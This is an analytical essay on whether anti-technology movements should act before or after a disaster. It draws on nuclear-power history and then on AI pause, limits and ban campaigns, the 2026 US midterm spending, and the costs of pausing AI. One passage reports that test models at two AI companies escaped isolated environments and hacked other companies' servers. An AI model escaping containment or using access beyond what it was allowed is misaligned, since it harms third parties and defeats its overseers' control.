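By 1987, the public was most hostile to nuclear power in the countries that had built the least of it, except in Britain. This pattern had not existed in 1978. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that public opinion followed the movements' results. In their view, people took a movement's success in stopping reactors as evidence that nuclear power was a problem, and came to accept nuclear power where the movement failed and they could not change the outcome.

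Waiting may be riskier than Collingridge's dilemma suggests, because opposition can fade as the technology spreads. France and Belgium became slightly more favourable to nuclear power despite Chernobyl. But the comparison covers only eight countries, and its Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990 instead of polls. Italy also fits poorly with the idea that opinion follows policy. It gave up nuclear power after Chernobyl had turned the public against it, so opinion there probably changed first. Denmark is a better example, since its parliament had rejected nuclear power a year before the accident.

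Partial success may also keep a movement going. Between 1975 and 1989, anti-nuclear protests drew about 26,000 participants per million inhabitants in West Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, where movements had mixed success. The figure was 15,000 in the Netherlands, where the movement won early and then struggled to close the existing plants, and 9,000 in France, where it mostly lost. Small victories before a disaster could keep enough people organised to make use of it.

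### How long the opportunity lasts

Swedish surveys suggest that an accident changes opinion for a few years at most. Holmberg and Hedberg report that negative views of nuclear power rose by about 5 to 10 percentage points after Three Mile Island. In the September 1979 election survey, opponents outnumbered supporters by 5 points. By the March 1980 referendum, supporters led by 9 points, although much of that shift was due to the parties' campaigns. Opponents were ahead again in 1982.

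Chernobyl had even less visible effect in these surveys. Opponents led by 1 point in 1985 and by 3 in 1988, and in 1989 supporters led by 12. The series has no election survey between 1985 and 1988, so it misses any peak right after the accident. Even so, a movement that needed two years to write a bill and find allies would have missed most of the effect. The Riksdag set closing dates two years after the accident but later abandoned them.

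People may disagree about what a disaster means. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* uses the COVID-19 pandemic as its example of a huge focusing event that came with misinformation and political polarisation.

### No votes for prevention

A party that acts early and succeeds may get no credit, because the disaster it prevented never happens. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found evidence that American voters do not reward this kind of prevention. They matched presidential election results in more than 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief, which compensated people or repaired damage afterwards, and on preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings.

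Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain, although each dollar saved about $15 in future damage. By these estimates, $27,000 of relief won one extra vote, while the same amount spent on preparedness would have prevented about $400,000 in damage. The federal government spent roughly sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness.

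When Healy and Malhotra divided up the relief spending, they found that only direct payments to individuals won votes. Relief for public purposes, such as clearing debris, was just as visible as a cheque to a farmer but won no more votes than spending on preparedness. Voters may therefore be rewarding money they receive themselves, rather than ignoring harms they never see. If so, a party that restricts a technology could win votes by paying compensation, as long as people notice the payments, which many Canadians did not.

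Surveys are more encouraging than the election results. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino in which opposition to preparedness spending came from a lack of information about its advantages rather than from inexperience with disasters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 article arguing that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. Both findings are compatible with the election results, because people can favour flood defences without choosing a president on that basis.

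A restriction would probably do worse than preparedness spending at the polls. Flood defences cost local people very little, and people can see the wall. A ban takes something away from people, and the party has to ask them to believe that it prevented a disaster. The party therefore has good reason not to expect gratitude, but this is a weak reason to wait. The prevention party imagined earlier, which banned a technology that nobody yet used, did not need voters to be grateful as long as they did not mind the ban.

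### Making a restriction last

A disaster can help a movement win a vote, but the industry will still be there when people stop worrying. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik examined why some American reforms survived and others were undone after Congress passed them. He argued that a reform lasts when it breaks up the groups that would want to reverse it, or gives other groups a reason to defend it.

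Congress deregulated airline fares and routes in 1978 and later closed the agency that had controlled them. Some old airlines went bankrupt, new ones grew, and the survivors invested in route networks that would have made no sense under the old rules. Hardly anyone with influence wanted to bring those rules back. The Tax Reform Act of 1986, by contrast, removed many tax breaks in exchange for lower rates but left in place the same committees and lobbyists, who soon began adding new breaks.

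Patashnik mostly studied reforms that served a broad public interest, and few of them restricted a technology, but his argument fits the nuclear cases well. Sweden's 2010 deadline left the reactors running for decades, and their owners stayed in business with a strong reason to seek a change of policy. Germany's phase-out eventually led the owners to dismantle their plants. So a law passed after a disaster is not necessarily more durable than one passed before it. An early law faces a smaller industry lobby, but after a disaster the law's opponents have less credibility, at least for a while.

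### An illustrative comparison

A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and success means a restriction that lasts.

Suppose a movement that seeks office now has a 0.2 chance of winning and passing its restriction, which then has a 0.3 chance of lasting. Its chance of success is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If it waits, there is a 0.5 chance of a failure that society survives and that comes before lock-in. After such a failure, the movement has a 0.4 chance of winning and passing its restriction, which then has a 0.6 chance of lasting. Its chance of success is now 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, twice what it would be without waiting.

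If the chance of a survivable failure happening in time is only 0.2, waiting gives 0.048, so acting now is slightly better. With the other numbers unchanged, the two strategies are equal when that chance is 0.25. People who disagree about waiting may therefore agree about voters and disagree only about how the technology is likely to fail.

| Strategy | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
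| Act now | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Wait, with a timely failure fairly likely | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Wait, with a timely failure unlikely | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.6 | 0.048 |
| Wait and prepare, with a timely failure unlikely | 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Act now, then try again after a fairly likely failure | 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.12 | 0.173 |
| The same, but the early attempt halves the later chance | 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.06 | 0.116 |

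Preparation can make waiting the better choice. If drafting laws, training candidates and finding allies now raises the later chance of victory to 0.5 and of durability to 0.7, waiting is better than seeking power now, even when a timely failure is unlikely. But much of this preparation is hard to do without campaigning, and some of it, such as learning how a ministry works, is hard without holding office.

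The simple version also assumes that a movement gets only one attempt. If it can try now and try again later, and the first attempt doesn't hurt the second, its chance rises to about 0.17, which is better than waiting. According to the discredit argument, the early attempt spoils the later one. With these numbers, the early attempt would have to cut the later chance by nearly half to make waiting the better choice. The Swedish Centre Party still got its referendum after a failed first attempt, but American prohibitionists never got a serious second chance.

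The calculation assigns no value to a temporary restriction, although that might be all the ceiling party needed. It also leaves out the harm done while the movement waits. Finally, it counts all outcomes without a timely failure as equal, though a technology that turns out to be safe is a much better outcome than a disaster too large for society to recover from.

### Depending on harm

Some people would object to waiting for a visible failure even if it worked. A movement whose plan depends on a disaster has a reason to hope for one, and the victims would be people it claims to protect. It might also be tempted to oppose modest safety measures because they would calm the public and delay the crisis. Kaczynski went further and told revolutionaries to promote stress and instability in industrial society, so they would be helping to cause the suffering that was supposed to win people over.

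The usual reply is that preparing for a failure doesn't mean wishing for it, just as a hospital that trains for plane crashes doesn't want them to happen. Milton Friedman made a similar point about politics in 1982, when he wrote that only a crisis produces real change and that economists should keep alternatives ready. If the disaster is coming anyway, a movement that has already drafted a workable law may prevent the next one.

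That reply is convincing only if the movement also tries to prevent the disaster it is preparing for, just as hospitals that prepare for plane crashes do not lobby against air safety rules. A movement can show its commitment to prevention by supporting measures that make a failure less likely, even when they help the industry's reputation or delay the movement's chance of power. This will sometimes be a sacrifice. An anti-nuclear party that votes for better reactor safety may help keep reactors open for decades, and some of its members will think it has been co-opted.

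## How AI movements have used lobbying, elections and protest

Two events in 2026 gave people who want to stop or slow advanced AI an opportunity. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, disclosed that models they were testing had broken out of isolated environments and hacked other companies' servers. In November, Americans elected a new Congress. The groups hoping to use this opportunity had prepared in very different ways and disagreed about what to ask for.

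### A pause, limits or lower electricity bills

Some of these groups want an AI pause. Others want AI limits, which let development continue under rules on how companies build or use AI. Several want a permanent ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Many other people object to the data centres that AI runs on, for reasons that may have little to do with AI.

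| Group | What it wants | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A pause, secured by an international treaty | Legal protests and volunteer lobbying |
| Stop AI | A permanent ban on superintelligence | Protest, including illegal blockades |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence, and binding rules for other powerful systems | Briefing legislators, and publicity |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | An international halt to development | Research, books and draft agreements |
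| Safety researchers in laboratories and government | Mostly limits, such as testing and disclosure | Persuading colleagues and officials |
| Local opponents of data centres | Fewer data centres nearby, or stricter conditions on them | Council meetings and local ballots |

People who work inside AI companies can support stricter limits than the ones they work on. When two members of Congress proposed a pause and a ban on superintelligence in September 2026, current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including one who works on safety at OpenAI, according to the Associated Press article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

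The opponents of data centres are the largest of these groups and have the least in common with the others. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent of whom opposed having data centres in their community. Asked to explain their views, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry, so people with that view made up at most a fifth of the opponents.

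### The dispute over a mass movement

Until recently, most AI safety work happened out of public view. In a 2025 report, Social Change Lab, which also studied the Just Stop Oil protests, criticised AI safety advocacy as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy" (quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*). The group argued that social movements suit a technology that changes quickly and unpredictably, and that they could push companies and governments to be as cautious as the public wants.

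Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the report, takes the climate movement as her model. Some climate groups tried to change how the public thought about the problem, while others campaigned locally or became activist shareholders in energy companies. She thinks these different approaches worked because the groups all wanted less warming. AI's critics have no common goal yet, and she isn't sure that screenwriters, neighbours of data centres and people who fear extinction could agree on one.

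The writer Anton Leicht argued in September 2025 that a popular movement would do harm. He thought that people with simplistic messages would probably capture it and "muddy the policy conversation" with unworkable proposals, and that it would let opponents lump careful organisations together with protesters whom the public regards as cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, gave Transformer the example of data centres' water use. Many opponents of data centres worry about it, but safety researchers often disagree with them about the facts.

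Events since then partly support Leicht. The biggest popular mobilisation over AI has been against data centres, and a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. PauseAI replies that the public will have a movement about AI anyway, so safety groups should give it a clear demand. This seems right. To disagree, Leicht would have to believe that the movement would choose better policies without safety groups.

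PauseAI is best known for its protests, but its founder, Joep Meindertsma, says most of its results have come from volunteers who write to politicians and meet them. The protests attract more volunteers and help them get meetings, because politicians can see that the volunteers speak for other people. One Australian volunteer recalls a politician's aide saying that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. If that is typical, a few dozen letters could make a difference. PauseAI also says a member of the European Parliament told the group she agreed with its position but needed more public support.

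PauseAI is still far from providing that support. It had spent less than $600,000 in three years, and the London march in February 2026 that it calls the largest AI safety protest so far drew about 300 people. Its account of its progress also calls for some caution. It says people at an assembly after the march came round to a pause, but one attendee remembers them listing their worries and says the organisers had settled on the demand beforehand.

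Some safety researchers prefer to work as moderates because asking a company for a cheap safeguard forces them to learn how it makes decisions, and its staff will point out their mistakes. In their view, radicals can go on imagining the companies as faceless villains. A PauseAI volunteer with a background in machine learning called this unfair, since the group had run a campaign about specific testing commitments by Google DeepMind. But the volunteer admitted that it was hard to have real conversations with people at the laboratories. Moderates depend on such access, which a company can withdraw.

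A few activists have gone further than PauseAI. Michael Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's London offices for a week in 2025 because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day protest. The fast drew attention, but DeepMind continued its work. That November, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that authorities attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Studies of radical flanks suggest that moderates do best when they keep their distance from more extreme groups, but this is hard when the public can barely tell the groups' names apart.

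### What insiders have gained and lost

Insiders have the longest list of results, but several were later revoked or postponed. Transformer credits them with parts of President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to disclose information about their models, and with testing and transparency requirements in the EU's AI Act of 2024. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules for general-purpose models, which include much of the testing that safety advocates wanted, have applied since August 2025.

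In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later.

Britain's AI Security Institute has lasted better. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023 and recruited researchers from leading laboratories to test new models, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. Part of the reason must be that an institute has staff, a budget and a reputation, whereas a new president can end an executive order with a signature. The institute also threatens companies less, because it cannot stop them from releasing a model.

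British campaigners have tried to add pressure from outside. In 2025 PauseAI's British chapter got 60 parliamentarians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. ControlAI, which spends far more than PauseAI, persuaded over 100 parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. By Gamson's measures, the parliamentarians' support counts as acceptance, and a law would be the new advantage. The campaign is asking the governing Labour Party to keep its 2024 manifesto promise of binding rules for the developers of those systems.

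### Two funding networks

In the United States, much of the fight over AI in 2026 was about who would sit in Congress. American law lets committees called super PACs raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched a network of them called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million. Its main donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Its aim was to replace differing state laws with a single, light set of federal rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC punished candidates who favoured regulation and gave money to allies in both parties.

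Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up a rival network, Public First, to support candidates who wanted more regulation.

These networks did not always campaign on AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes an advertisement by Leading the Future that praised a Texas Republican as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". Winning an election with such advertisements does not show that a candidate has persuaded voters about AI.

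Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had led the effort to pass New York's law on advanced AI. He lost the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in the US House of Representatives. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Since the side with more money lost, it is hard to attribute the result to money.

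A defeat like this can still scare other legislators. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the industry, says the network wanted to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. But the attack on Bores also hurt the network. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not donate again.

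### Candidates who called for a pause

The hacking incidents made politicians bolder. On 23 and 24 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports that the House version would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules, nobody could train or modify a system that took at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

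The bill therefore contains all three demands: a pause, limits and a ban. MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar* reports that Casar stressed he did not want to halt all AI development. He also wanted a verifiable treaty with China alongside the pause.

Two candidates in Michigan also called for a pause, and both won. William Lawrence, who ran for the House, already had experience of outside pressure as a co-founder of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. WKAR's *Lawrence calls for pause on advanced AI development, federal jobs program* (2026) reports that he also wanted to make companies liable for harm, halt data centre construction and negotiate an international treaty. He said of the risk that AI might kill everyone, "Even if there was a 1% chance, that would be too great." Abdul El-Sayed, who ran for the Senate, wanted a pause until a federal agency was ready to regulate AI, according to Common Dreams'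 *El-Sayed Releases Policy Proposal to Get AI Development 'Under Control'*.

Both candidates proposed a pause and won competitive races, but it is unclear whether the pause won either of them any votes. Lawrence built his campaign around the cost of living and data centres (CBS News, *Progressive William Lawrence beats GOP Rep. Tom Barrett in key Michigan district*). His Republican opponent also promised to regulate advanced AI, and Lawrence took the lead only at about two in the morning. The priorities he named after winning included defence spending and data centres but not the pause (Michigan Public, *Barrett concedes to Lawrence as Democrats net another battleground victory*, 2026). El-Sayed won by about 52 per cent to 46. WKAR's *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan Senate race, making history* (2026) lists the main subjects of that campaign as the economy, health care, tariffs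 and Trump's policies.

Neither major American party has adopted an AI pause as its position, though the day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona asked her fellow Democrats to put one at the top of their agenda.

The elected supporters of a pause are mostly on the left of the Democratic Party. A pause movement made up mainly of Democrats could shrink once their party won the presidency, as the antiwar movement did. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had tried to win support from both parties. The speakers scheduled for its assembly in September included Sanders, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

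### Spending and wins in November

Democrats took both houses of Congress on 3 November. Both funding networks claimed success, and NDTV Profit's figures let each of them do so:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |
| Share who won | 85% | 59% |
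| Spending per winner | About $1.3 million | About $6.3 million |

Leading the Future's far higher success rate is weak evidence that it was more effective, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. If 40 of the 48 had a 97 per cent chance of winning without any help, and the other eight had a 30 per cent chance, they would have won about 41 races even if the network had spent nothing. These chances are invented to illustrate the problem.

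Its riskier choices did badly. The network and a closely linked committee spent between $4 million and $5 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The network also backed losing Republicans in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina. But Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat it had supported in a primary, kept a contested seat in Florida. Neither network took many such risks. The two put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept that HR NEWS summarises.

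The national swing to the Democrats also makes Public First's results harder to interpret. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that several Republicans backed by an affiliate lost, while the Democrats it backed did better. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so we would expect this pattern whatever the candidates thought about AI.

Its best-known winners were Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had led the work on major laws limiting AI in California and Colorado. California's law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Colorado's dealt with discrimination by automated systems. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, but he was running in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win. Rutinel's win is more interesting because he took a closely divided district from the Republicans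 and made his work on AI central to his campaign (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*), though the national swing also favored him.

Contests between members of the same party are better evidence, because a national swing cannot decide them. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat a more left-wing Democrat in March with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. In Los Angeles, a smaller group called Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez, who lost to another Democrat. Bores lost despite even more financial support. Two wins and a loss are too few to prove much, and many other issues were involved in all three races.

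Winning candidates may also ignore the donors who paid for advertisements supporting them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state regulation that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal safeguards.

But Leading the Future needs less from the candidates it helps elect than Public First does. A federal law must pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto. The obstacles that helped American opponents of nuclear power now favour the AI industry, because companies can build their systems unless Congress acts.

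### How much AI mattered to voters

Survey results seem to conflict on how much AI affected the election. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found in October that 44 per cent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote, ranking it eleventh of sixteen issues. Yet NBC's exit poll found that 56 per cent considered data centres a crucial or major factor. Some news reports say that figure also covers AI.

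Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, split the 56 per cent into 23 per cent who said "crucial" and 33 per cent who said "major". The 23 per cent fits quite well with the Associated Press' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026), in which about a quarter of roughly 100,000 voters surveyed called AI crucial. The 56 per cent looks higher mostly because it also counts "major". Voters could call as many issues important as they liked, so an issue's rank is more informative than its percentage. About nine in ten said the cost of living was crucial or major.

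AI probably helped the Democrats in some places in the 2026 midterms, especially where they could tie it to electricity bills, but they had enough votes without it. In Associated Press' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026), about two-thirds of voters said Trump's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voted Democratic. Those Democratic voters made up roughly 53 per cent of the electorate. It is therefore hard to believe one investment analyst's view, reported in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, that the results looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump.

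Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures to restrict data centres, and 40 passed. Another tracker's early count was 33, with about a dozen results still to come. Campaigners tend to force such votes where opposition is already strong, and Ohio had 21 of them. But the opposition crosses party lines. In Pew's survey, 44 per cent of Republican voters disliked leaders who support data centres nearby, and only 14 per cent liked such leaders.

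### Support for regulation and support for a pause

Landes (2026) points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these local votes on data centres were mainly about bills, noise and the strain on local services. A town that rejects a data centre has not voted to stop anyone from training a model, and the developer can build the centre somewhere else.

General polls about regulation also don't distinguish people who want companies to test models before releasing them from people who want all frontier development to stop. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development. In Britain, 72 per cent told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023.

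By the autumn of 2026, about two-thirds of American voters in NBC's exit poll and about six in ten in the Associated Press survey thought AI would do society more harm than good. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says a pause is broadly popular. He may be right, but to find out, pollsters would have to specify what the pause would stop and for how long, and offer milder rules as an alternative.

### Anthropic's money

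Anthropic, which builds some of the most advanced AI models, funds much of the campaign for regulation. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, part of the Public First network. Without that money, the network would have been a much weaker opponent for Leading the Future.

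Anthropic may simply believe in regulation. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and in September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow its pace. It also has a commercial interest in the kind of regulation it gets. A large company can afford audits and safety reports that a small competitor cannot, and shared rules would stop rivals from gaining by being less careful. Both explanations could be true, and either would give Anthropic reason to support rules that let it keep building.

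A movement that wants a pause can't treat Public First's victories as its own. Public First spent about a hundred times as much on the 2026 elections as PauseAI had ever spent, which gives Anthropic far more influence than PauseAI over what politicians understand by "AI safety". Some people in the debate over PauseAI fear co-optation, in which companies write the rules, sit on the body that enforces them and win exemptions for their own safety research. There is no evidence that Anthropic plans this, but candidates who take its help have a reason to prefer rules it would accept. Lawrence avoided the problem by refusing money from corporate committees, but few candidates in close races will want to do the same.

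## Would governing on an AI pause discredit its advocates?

No party has governed on a promise to pause AI, so there are no election results to learn from. The available evidence consists of cost estimates, draft treaties and a few cases in which companies stopped training for some weeks. Based on this evidence, the argument that a pause would discredit its advocates is fairly convincing if the government takes away AI systems people already use. If it only forbade better systems, falling share prices and foreign competitors would be a greater threat to it than angry users.

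### Three ways to pause

- Withdrawal. The government orders companies to switch off systems above some level of capability, including ones the public uses.
- A two-year ceiling. People keep the systems they have, but for two years nobody may train more capable ones.
- A threshold halt. Development continues until a model fails a stated danger test, and then stops until developers can show that it is safe to go on. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a version for companies, in which a developer whose model fails stops the related work and tells its competitors, who stop too.

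| | Withdrawal | Two-year ceiling | Threshold halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users lose | Tools they rely on | Improvements they have not seen | Nothing before the halt, then improvements |
| Investors lose | Present revenue and future growth | Future growth | A little at once, because a halt is possible, and much more if it comes |
| Builders and workers lose | Jobs at AI companies and at firms that depend on their products | Orders for new data centres, and some research jobs | The same as under a ceiling, but at a date nobody can plan for |
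| How soon | Within days | Share prices at once, building work over a year or two | Unknown |
| Whom they would blame | The government | The government, at least for the share prices | The government, the testers or the company whose model failed |

### What users would notice

Withdrawal comes closest to Kaczynski's example because the hardship would be immediate and widespread. ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025, and about 22 per cent of American firms were using AI by mid-2026, according to Census figures that the Minneapolis Fed reported. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists attachment and reactance (resentment at losing a choice) among the things that will shape how people respond to AI. Users showed both in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a newer model. So many complained that the company brought GPT-4o back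 for paying customers within days.

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, criticised the order, and the government suffered no visible political damage from it. But an independent regulator had made the decision, and ChatGPT had been public for only four months.

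The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, modelled what customers lose when a company diverts its computing power to safety research. The scenario starts when AI can do all the software engineering in AI research and ends when it surpasses top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. In one of the cheapest plans that met Gan's limits on danger and delay, customers got no service at all for seven and a half months. They lost about half the value they would otherwise have received over two years, but only 4 per cent over five years, because later services were worth so much more. House elections are held every two years, so American voters would have the larger loss in mind.

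Under a two-year ceiling, customers might gain at first. In Gan's model, a company at full speed uses 45 per cent of its computing power to serve customers. If it stopped all research and devoted all its computing power to them, Gan's formula implies that its services would immediately be worth about 50 per cent more. For about thirteen months, customers would be better off than without a pause. After that, the missing improvements would outweigh the extra computing power. The numbers are illustrative, but companies would probably find uses for the spare chips. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported that leading laboratories feared they had bought too little computing power to meet demand.

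The improvements people would miss during a pause might be enormous or quite modest. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculated scenarios in which AI adds from 5 to 58 percentage points to cumulative economic growth by 2030. Guthmann (2026), in *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, complained of not having seen a good analysis of how much of this growth a pause would forgo. Most voters would not notice the loss, but an opposition could find patients whose diseases a better model might have helped to cure, and the government would find it hard to answer them.

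### What investors, builders and workers would lose

Investors would notice a pause immediately. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI, according to a Financial Times count. Open Magazine's *AI Investment Collapse Could Expose US Economy to Shock* reports a calculation by the investment bank Jefferies that AI-related spending drove nearly half of American growth in 2025. This probably overstates AI's contribution, since the United States imports much of the equipment. If a pause halved the four companies' spending, the direct loss would be a little over 1 per cent of American GDP, or about half of a normal year's growth.

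One of the few published estimates of the total cost is Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), by a private investor who was worried about his own shares. He imagines an international agency enforcing a two-year pause from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 per cent, and AI progress slows to a fifth of its former speed. His median estimates for share values are:

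| Sector | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI laboratories | −69% | −64% |
| Semiconductors | −56% | −50% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Largest cloud and internet companies | −34% | −24% |
| Companies outside AI | −12% | −1% |
| S&P 500 index | −28% | −18% |

These figures depend on the assumption that, without a pause, investors in 2028 would expect economic growth to reach 30 per cent a year by 2040. Investors who expected less growth would lose less. When he varied how much growth depends on AI and how much AI depends on new training, the immediate fall in the index ranged from 19 to 36 per cent. The length of the pause made little difference. The index fell by 27.5 per cent with a one-year pause and 29.6 per cent with a four-year pause, presumably because he expects regulation to slow progress afterwards as well. If he is right, a party would do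 little to reassure investors by promising a short pause.

A fall in AI spending would spread losses to other people, according to Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute. Shareholders would spend less, and the suppliers of servers, building materials and labour would lose orders. Large data centres take years to build, as Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains, so a pause would leave some sites half finished. The workers on those sites would know that they had lost their jobs because of the pause. Their neighbours might welcome it, since many towns have voted to restrict data centres.

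Voters would probably blame the party for the fall in share prices, which would start as soon as the party looked likely to win. About six in ten American adults own shares, often through a pension. But the party could survive a fall of this size. The S&P 500 fell by about 25 per cent between January and October 2022, and in November the governing Democrats lost only nine House seats and gained one in the Senate. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the pause party, because nobody caused the 2022 fall on purpose.

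If the pause began soon after an election, the next one would be nearly two years away. By then, in Bayesian Investor's model, companies outside AI would have recovered almost completely, and the remaining damage would fall mostly on AI companies and their shareholders. That is well short of the mass unemployment in Kaczynski's example. He expects "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", but also pressure from voters worried about their jobs to keep it strong. The pause could cost a party the next election, but probably only if there were also a recession or some other failure.

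A threshold halt would spread the market's reaction over time. Suppose investors see a one-in-four chance of a halt that would cut share values by 28 per cent. Prices should fall by about 7 per cent when the law passes, and by the rest only if a model fails the test. The party could then cite the failed test as its reason, but it would still have to persuade people that a laboratory result they had never heard of justified the loss.

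### Why a pause needs states

All this expense would be wasted if development continued elsewhere. A company can stop only its own training, whereas a government can license large training runs, inspect data centres and prosecute people who break the rules, though it may not be able to do so quickly. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, American agencies usually need 12 to 24 months to write a rule, and a single judge can then suspend it. The comment is a weak source, but it is an ordinary account of how rule-making works. A party that wanted a two-year ceiling would do better to write the numerical limit into the law.

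The most detailed proposal for a binding pause is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for a coalition led by the United States and China. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train a new system with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, and training runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train. Anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions against violators, and could go on to disrupt their projects by other means.

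The draft also bans some research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. Better methods have been cutting the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could match a forbidden run of 10²⁴ in a little over four years. To enforce the research ban, officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes inspectors might work for a technical body with staff from several signatory countries. An opposition party would describe this as letting Chinese officials into American laboratories.

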